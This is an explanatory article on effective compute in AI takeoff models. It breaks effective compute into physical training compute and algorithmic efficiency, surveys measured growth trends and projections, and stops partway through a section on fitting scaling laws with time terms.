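# Physical compute growth and effective compute in AI takeoff models

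## What effective compute means and how it splits into two factors

The amount of computation used to train the largest AI models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. Over the same period, researchers have found ways to get the same performance with less computation. Effective compute combines both trends into one number, the amount of computation that an older, fixed set of training methods would have needed to match a newer model. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI might reach a given level of ability and how long "takeoff" would last. Takeoff is the passage from AI that can do a modest part of human cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it.

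*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, gave an early definition of effective compute and a first estimate. The same year, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report forecast advanced AI from the computation needed to train something like a human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of extra training compute. Later takeoff models kept that conversion and added the effect of AI on AI research, according to the survey of earlier work in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

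### The terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Physical training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest training run up to 2023 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP.

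FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do each second. A run's total FLOP is the combined peak speed of its chips, times the run's length in seconds, times the fraction of peak speed the chips reach. That fraction is typically 30–50% in large runs, Epoch AI notes, because chips spend time waiting for data. For example, a cluster with a peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, running at 40% of that peak for thirty days, does about 10^25 FLOP.

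Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a developer gets from each of those operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capabilities, so halving the requirement doubles efficiency. In practice, researchers divide the compute needed at a reference date by the compute needed now, which avoids the awkward units of an inverse. For example, Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a newer network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the record-setting image classifier of 2012, with 44 times fewer FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency on that task was therefore 44 times its 2012 level. The newer network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, which together give the 44-fold reduction.

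The same term can also apply to running a finished model, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explicitly distinguishes from training. Here the term applies only to training.

A closely related quantity, the compute-equivalent gain, measures the effect of a single improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes how to estimate it. Researchers train a model as well as possible with compute C and measure its performance, then add the improvement, keep C the same, and measure again. They estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to reach the second score. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

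The size of the gain depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks with roughly a twentieth of the training compute, so the gain there is above 20. But a calculator helps little with most other tasks, while extra training compute tends to help with nearly all of them. Davidson and colleagues offer the measure as a rough guide to how much an improvement matters, and warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be equivalent to five times the compute overall.

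### The identity and its arithmetic

With C for physical training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency relative to the reference date, effective compute E is

E = A × C

At the reference date, A is 1 and effective compute equals physical compute, but the two diverge afterwards. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, on takeoff speeds gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

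Hernandez and Brown applied this identity loosely in their own estimate. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The 25-fold figure came from image classification, but the largest runs were for things like board games, video games and language. They thought 25 was probably too low for those tasks, and they called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, which seems right.

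Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log A + log C

Growth rates therefore add when expressed as logarithms per year. A convenient unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Davidson's report splits physical compute further, into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run, so it adds three growth rates instead of two.

If physical compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year.

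| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (C) | 4.5× | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 58% |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 42% |
| Effective compute (E) | 13.5× | 1.13 | 3.2 months | 100% |

We calculate the shares in logarithms because shares of the absolute increase depend on which factor we count first. Suppose effective compute (E) starts at 1, and over a year compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, so E reaches 13.5. If we count compute first, it raises E from 1 to 4.5, which is 3.5 of the 12.5 units gained, or 28%. If we count algorithms first, they raise E from 1 to 3, and compute then raises it from 3 to 13.5, which is 10.5 of the 12.5 units, or 84%. In base-10 logarithms, compute contributes 0.65 of the total 1.13 in either order, or 58%, and this share stays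 the same over any number of years if the growth rates hold.

Comparing the raw factors is also misleading, because it makes the smaller one look negligible. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The second factor is about 45 times the first, but on a logarithmic scale algorithms contributed 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues describe physical compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds"; these figures put it at 58%, which matches the example above by coincidence.

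The rates in the example are illustrative. They match the ones that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses for training, before any later refinement of the model, but published estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5 times a year for compute and 2 to 6 times for algorithms, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a combined figure of about 10. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10 times a year instead of 3, compute's share would drop from 58% to 40%, even with compute growth unchanged.

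### The picture behind the definition

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the definition with a graph. The horizontal axis is training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis is some measure of capability. Training the same kind of model with more compute traces a rising line. A better algorithm reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the old one.

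On a logarithmic axis, a constant factor is a constant distance. If the new algorithm needs a third of the compute at every level of performance, its line sits log 3 to the left of the old one. More physical compute moves the developer to the right along whichever line is in use. Both changes are horizontal distances on the same axis, so their sum is the growth in effective compute.

One can also read the gap between the lines vertically, as extra capability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The vertical reading needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability, and benchmark percentages are poorly suited to that, whereas the horizontal reading only needs a judgement that two models perform equally well. A large part of the appeal of effective compute as a unit is that nobody has to say how much smarter a tenfold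 increase makes a model.

The main assumption here is that the shift is the same at every scale. The line can have any shape, but the new line must be a copy of the old one moved sideways. Performance then depends on A and C only through their product, so ten times the compute is interchangeable with ten times the efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a small model and ten in a huge one. In that case, A would be a function of C rather than a single number. *GATE* keeps the simpler version anyway, arguing that it is useful enough and that major AI laboratories plan with it.

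*GATE* lists another limitation that the graph does not show. Algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for what AI can already do faster than it extends what AI can do. Hernandez and Brown had the opposite concern, that the first system to achieve something may need far less compute than scaling up its predecessors would have, and a measurement that starts from that system will miss this gain. Both problems arise because old methods have mostly not been run at very large scale.

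### Three effects of compute growth

Using the identity to find the effect of compute while holding A fixed is valid for one purpose, but growth in C can also change A, in two quite different ways.

The direct effect is the one-for-one rise in E when C grows and A stays fixed. In the example, it is a factor of 4.5 a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. It is the part of the growth in effective compute that consists of more operations, and the 58% share refers only to this part.

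Some known algorithms may have a larger compute-equivalent gain in bigger training runs. If so, efficiency would rise as training runs grew even if invention stopped today, which is called the scale effect. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency A rises by 0.2% for each 1% rise in compute C. Then multiplying compute by 4.5 also multiplies efficiency by about 1.35, so effective compute E grows by a factor of roughly 6 instead of 4.5. The size of the effect depends on the reference algorithm, since an algorithm compared with itself has an efficiency of 1 at any scale.

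The research effect comes from compute that companies use outside the final training run, to test ideas in experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. More of this compute can lead to new algorithms, which raise A at every scale or at some. This effect is the relevant one for the broadest question, which is how much faster or slower AI would progress if the total supply of compute grew at a different rate. It depends on more than training compute, and the benefit arrives with a delay because people or machines must first do the research.

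Some of the 42% that the example assigns to algorithms may actually come from the scale effect or the research effect, so the figure is not a forecast of how much growth would remain if compute stopped growing.

### How long the old team has to adapt

Defining effective compute as "the compute that older methods would have needed" leaves open how much those methods may be adapted to use more compute, and the answer depends on how much adaptation is allowed. Someone given a thousand times more compute would at least adjust the settings, and with time they might rethink the design.

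In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, proposed a quantitative definition for a survey it was preparing with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters needed it to judge whether progress had tripled in speed. METR defines the effective compute scale-up between an earlier model and a later one as the factor by which the earlier model's compute would have had to grow to match the later model using the algorithms of the earlier model's time, if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger budget. If the later model used twice the compute and had algorithms that halve the compute needed for the same performance, the scale-up is 4.

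Other definitions make different allowances. Hernandez and Brown allowed more compute, more parameters, more data and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that." Davidson imagines experts in 2020 having two to five years to experiment before the big training run.

The split between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency depends on how much the old methods are allowed to adapt. Suppose a new model used 100 times the physical compute of an old one, and the old recipe, unchanged, would have needed 2,000 times the old compute to match it. Algorithmic efficiency is then 20. If the old team had three months to adapt its recipe, it might need only 1,000 times the old compute, which would lower efficiency to 10. With several years, it might need only 400 times, which would lower efficiency to 4. Compute's logarithmic share rises from 61% to 67% to 77% across these cases, although the two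 models are the same. Allowing more adaptation credits the old methods with improvements that a stricter definition would count as new algorithms. Growth figures from sources that allow different amounts of adaptation are therefore not strictly comparable, even when both are called effective compute.

Specifying three months, as METR does, makes the definition more precise, but what it defines is no easier to observe. Hernandez and Brown first thought in terms of what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped that version because nobody could observe it. The Epoch AI newsletter essay makes the same point about GPT-4: nobody can tell from data on released models what ten times its compute would have produced with the techniques of its day.

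Measuring effective compute also requires a way to judge whether two models perform equally well, which is difficult when one is far stronger and no single benchmark suits both. Earlier work often measured performance by how accurately a model predicts text, but this misses the gains from the later stages of training that produce reasoning models. METR therefore imagines a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

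## How fast physical training compute is growing

Physical compute is easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in effective compute, because counting operations doesn't require judging which models perform equally well. The physical compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five per year from about 2018 to 2025. There is little evidence on later runs because the leading developers rarely disclose how they train their models. Forecasters now rely on related figures, such as a company's stock of chips or its computing budget, and these grow at different rates.

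### The four factors of a training run

The compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

C = S × P × T × U

S is the amount spent on the cluster's hardware, P is the peak speed each dollar buys (in FLOP/s per dollar), T is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed the chips reach. For example, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each and have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, for a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

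Growth estimates exist for all four factors, though they come from different samples:

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the cluster (S) | 1.9× | 0.28 | 44% |
| Peak speed per dollar (P) | 1.33× | 0.12 | 20% |
| Run length (T) | 1.53× | 0.18 | 29% |
| Utilisation (U) | 1.1× | 0.04 | 7% |
| Training compute (C) | 4.2× | 0.63 | 100% |

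Epoch AI found that the purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance doubled every nine months, which gives the rates for S and P. For T and U, Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest models since 2018. The product of the four rates is 4.2, and Epoch AI's direct estimate of the growth rate of those models' training compute is 4.17. Such a close match is partly luck, especially as the utilisation figure comes from only 22 models.

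In Epoch AI's own breakdown, which counts chips instead of dollars, the number of chips per run grew 1.69 times a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41 times, so larger clusters contributed more than faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger machines, which by then held more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

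Another common cost figure does not fit into this formula because it already includes run length, T. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Amortised cost includes only the part of the hardware's working life that a run uses, so a run twice as long costs about twice as much. Multiplying the figure by growth in run length would therefore count that growth twice.

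### Which factors can keep growing

Utilisation has the least room. A developer at 40% who somehow reached 100% would gain a factor of 2.5, once.

Run length also has a limit, for a less obvious reason. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but starting later gives it better chips and better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length T is proportional to

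T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and hardware price-performance 1.35 times, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months, and estimates that frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027. The interval on that date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029.

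If run length stopped growing and the other factors continued, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year instead of 4.2. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best run length, to under five months if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold. So the two factors of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, are not fully independent, even leaving research aside.

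Price-performance has improved slowly and steadily, and none of these estimates implies a date when it must stop improving. Spending has contributed the most to compute growth, but it is limited by what investors will pay, as discussed with the projections below.

### Two ways to estimate a run

When a developer discloses the size of a model and its training data, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

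where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

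The formula works well for a conventional language model, although it leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text. In "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active parameters. Using the total could overestimate compute several times over. The formula works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and developers seldom report how many tokens they generate.

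The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the cluster's combined peak speed by the length of the run and the utilisation. GPT-3's run took about 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed the chips would have done 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and they actually did about 20% of that. An outsider who knew the cluster and the dates but assumed a typical utilisation of 40% would have estimated GPT-3's compute at twice its real value.

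The hardware method is often the only one available for a recent closed model, and several of its inputs are guesses. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, the low ends give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.7 × 10^26. Even with utilisation held fixed, these estimates differ by nearly a factor of five, which is about a year of growth at the usual trend.

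The choice of number format can change the hardware estimate by another factor of two, though it doesn't affect the 6ND formula. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about double its 16-bit peak. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the same chips would have done about twice as many operations in the same time. A change of format can also cause a one-off jump in a trend. Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread in past cycles, so the jump would look like somewhat faster growth over those years.

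Both methods also need a rule for which compute to count as part of a training run. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, counting the large model's own training could increase the small one's total by a factor of ten or more.

### The measured trend

Epoch AI's most detailed study of the trend uses data up to May 2024 and covers two main groups of models. "Notable" models have, for example, a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised benchmark or many users. "Frontier" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

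| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

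Training compute for language models grew fast before 2020 mostly because they started small and were catching up with the largest models of any kind. Once GPT-3 reached that level, growth slowed to about the general rate, so the figure of 9.5 is a poor guide to future growth.

Frontier growth also slowed around 2018. One explanation Epoch AI tentatively offers is that early researchers used far less computing power than was available to them, so they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

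The size of that slowdown depends heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute for simulated games. Including them lowers the estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Excluding them seems reasonable because modern language models do not descend from them. Still, it is concerning that two models change the estimate this much, and reinforcement learning, which made them outliers, is now a growing part of language-model training.

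Epoch AI also checked the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. At growth of 4 to 5 times a year, the projection gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 used. For Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with an estimated 5 × 10^25.

Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, as of September 2025, gives growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. A more recent Epoch AI summary gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In May 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, settled on 4.5. This is between Epoch AI's 5 and the scenario's estimate of about 4 times a year, which covers the best models inside AI companies, released or not, from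 late 2022 to May 2025.

The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute grew 4.3 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so the trend held until then. Growth of 4.5 times a year from Grok 4 would have taken the largest run past 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and to about 3 × 10^27 by October 2026. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters about the 10^27 threshold, with a deadline of June 2027.

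No public estimate seems to exist of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The lack of estimates is not evidence that growth has stopped, and the hardware for a much larger run exists or soon will. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table of data centres listed xAI's Colossus 2 site as reaching the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. At 40% utilisation for four months, that many chips could do about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times Grok 4's total. This calculation does not show whether anyone has used so many chips for one model.

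### Training runs, company compute and the world's chips

Little is known about individual training runs, and a series with better data may measure something else. "Compute" can mean at least three things: the operations in the largest training run, all the computing power a company uses, or the world's stock of AI chips. Chip stocks are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed.

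| Quantity | Unit | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model runs | FLOP | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | H100-equivalents | about 4× | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's data centres | gigawatts | about 3× | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's research and development compute | dollars | 1.8× | 2024–2025 |
| World stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents | 3.3× | since 2022 |

The OpenAI totals come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts the company's disclosed power capacity into about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents nearly all of these chips, so a list of chip owners would not count them as OpenAI's. The world figure comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data.

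Part of the spread in growth rates comes from the units used. Newer chips do more computation per watt and per dollar, so the same expansion looks smaller in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents, and smaller still in dollars. The rest of the spread reflects real differences in growth. The compute used in a training run can grow faster than the company's total if the run gets longer or uses a larger share of the chips, and a company's compute can grow faster than the world's if the company gets a larger share of the supply. Neither kind of faster growth can continue indefinitely.

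Over four years, training compute growing 5 times a year increases by a factor of 625, while the world's chip stock, growing 3.3 times a year, increases by a factor of about 119. A takeoff model that used the chip stock's growth rate for training compute would therefore underestimate training compute after four years by a factor of more than five. The same mistake can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. If effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, as in the earlier example, entering 3.3 instead of 4.5 for physical compute growth raises the estimate of algorithmic progress from 3 to 4.1 times a year.

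GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

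Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in post-training, developers shape it for particular uses. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, roughly, that they allowed developers to cut pre-training compute tenfold at the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now needed $20 million and $2 million. (How much of such a gain to credit to algorithms is a difficult question in itself.)

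OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this would have required more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI could spare while competitors were ahead in coding, so OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Allowing for better hardware, the 2025 spending would buy perhaps 2.4 times as many operations. Most of the research and development compute never went into a released model. Even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, days of training and price, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the 2024 total.

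The direct effect of compute on GPT-5 was therefore probably negative, because its training used fewer operations than GPT-4.5's. Meanwhile, the compute available for research more than doubled. A modeller who counted only the final training run would attribute more than all of the progress to better algorithms and miss the extra experiments that helped to find them. Counting the company's total compute instead would credit GPT-5 with operations that were not used to train it.

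GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5 times a year would have given a factor of 56. Larger models existed, but they were not clearly better. The trend for the largest runs therefore no longer described the best models, which are presumably the ones that matter for forecasting capabilities.

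Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon make up much of the total compute, after which further growth would again require larger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but there is no compute figure for it, so the prediction remains untested.

### Projections for the late 2020s

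*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, contains the most detailed projection behind a takeoff forecast. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or by a factor of 2.25 a year. This is roughly the product of a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from higher production. He expected production to depend mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor closely. He also projected that the leading company's share of the stock would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so its compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and 40-fold over the whole period.

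The compute used in each training run grows even faster in this scenario. By Lifland's reading, training compute for the best internal model rises from about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in May 2025 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP in May 2027. That is a fivefold increase each year, partly because the later run lasts twice as long.

Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. In May 2025, Lifland forecast that training compute would grow 4.5-fold a year through 2027 and 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. In orders of magnitude, annual growth would fall by about 70%, from 0.65 to 0.19. If price-performance kept improving 1.35-fold a year, spending, run length and utilisation would together add only 15% a year to reach the 1.55-fold rate.

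Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in September 2025 with a different argument, based on lead times. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a data centre for $3 billion worth takes one to two years, and investing $300 billion could require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion in one step, because nobody knows what it would earn. If they expand tenfold and wait for the results before deciding again, each round takes longer as lead times grow. OpenAI's compute, then worth over $15 billion, was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar value. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 if longer lead times slow its growth.

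The weak point is the assumption that investors wait. They might judge returns from benchmarks or early revenue, or start applying for permits before the funding is available. Construction can also be much faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be considerably smaller than its estimate. It also applies the argument to a company's stock of chips, not directly to training runs. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of the stock.

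Spending in 2026 shows little sign of a slowdown at the leading companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's internal forecast puts its data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, down from 3. If chips keep improving at their past rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow around 3.3 times a year, almost exactly Dean's rate for the leading company. The AI 2027 compute forecast has held up well so far, as Dean also projected a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then.

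Growth in the world's supply of AI compute has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6 times in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown within that period, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024. After Colossus 2, however, the mid-2026 table of sites shows no new record until October 2027, at about 2 million H100-equivalents, whereas the earlier trend would have put the record at nearly 5 million by then.

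OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Unless chip production sped up, their growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before their share reached 100%.

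Growth in physical training compute depends mostly on capital spending. AI companies and their suppliers of computing power were on course to invest close to $1 trillion in 2026, and the largest cloud companies had been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which further increases would require borrowing, outside investors or much higher revenue. If spending kept growing 70% a year and price-performance kept improving 1.35 times a year, the computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 2.3 times a year. It would grow 1.55 times a year if spending grew 15%, which matches the rate Lifland expects for training compute by 2031, and 1.35 times if spending stayed flat. To sustain growth of 4 times a year once the leading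 companies could no longer increase their share of computing power, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

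## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from released models

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency come from released models and require each model's training compute, release date and performance. Published central estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Compounded over three years, the ends of that range differ by a factor of about 8,000, a much wider gap than the one between the compute trends in the previous section.

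### Holding performance fixed

One method follows the definition of algorithmic efficiency directly and tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A researcher lists the models that reach that level and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier one, because they mark the smallest known requirement at each date. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against time, and the slope gives the annual rate at which this requirement falls.

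Two models are enough for a rough estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about 7.5 months apart. The later one performed better with roughly a tenth of the compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in compute per year.

The result depends heavily on the chosen performance level. Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models and found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, a 4.1-fold reduction per year. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months, a 1.7-fold reduction per year.

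Scher applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. He measured performance with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. These are some of the results:

| Index score reached | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
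| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median over all twelve levels is 16 times a year. Scher also averaged the logarithmic slopes, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60. The line for a score of 45 strongly affects that average. It falls by a factor of about 300 in less than seven months, and extrapolating this to a full year gives the 30,000. Without that level, the same weights give about 25 times a year.

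Short gaps between models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that a careless reading of these data could give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year. The paper also applies the fixed-performance method to its own capability scale and gets rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Two overlapping capability ranges give rates of 400 and 10.

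Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out. The method uses the lowest compute at each date, so a model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of about 200 times a year until he corrected a few such entries. Missing data can have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but there is no good estimate for it. The line therefore starts at Grok 3's compute, which is probably too high.

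### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The second method uses all the models at once, including those that never set a record. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and its training data, and adds terms that improve with time. Ho and colleagues fitted such an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. With some symbols renamed to avoid a clash with A, C and E above, the equation is

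L = L₀ + u × N^(−α) × e^(−at) + v × D^(−β) × e^(−bt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. The terms do the following:

- L₀ is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. Ho and colleagues set it to zero in their main fit, since their data pinned it down poorly and including it barely changed the result.
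- u × N^(−α) is the loss due to the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, at a speed that depends on the exponent α.
- v × D^(−β) is the loss due to the limited amount of training data.
- e^(−at) and e^(−bt) shrink those two losses every year, even for a model of the same size with the same amount of data. They represent better algorithms and better data.

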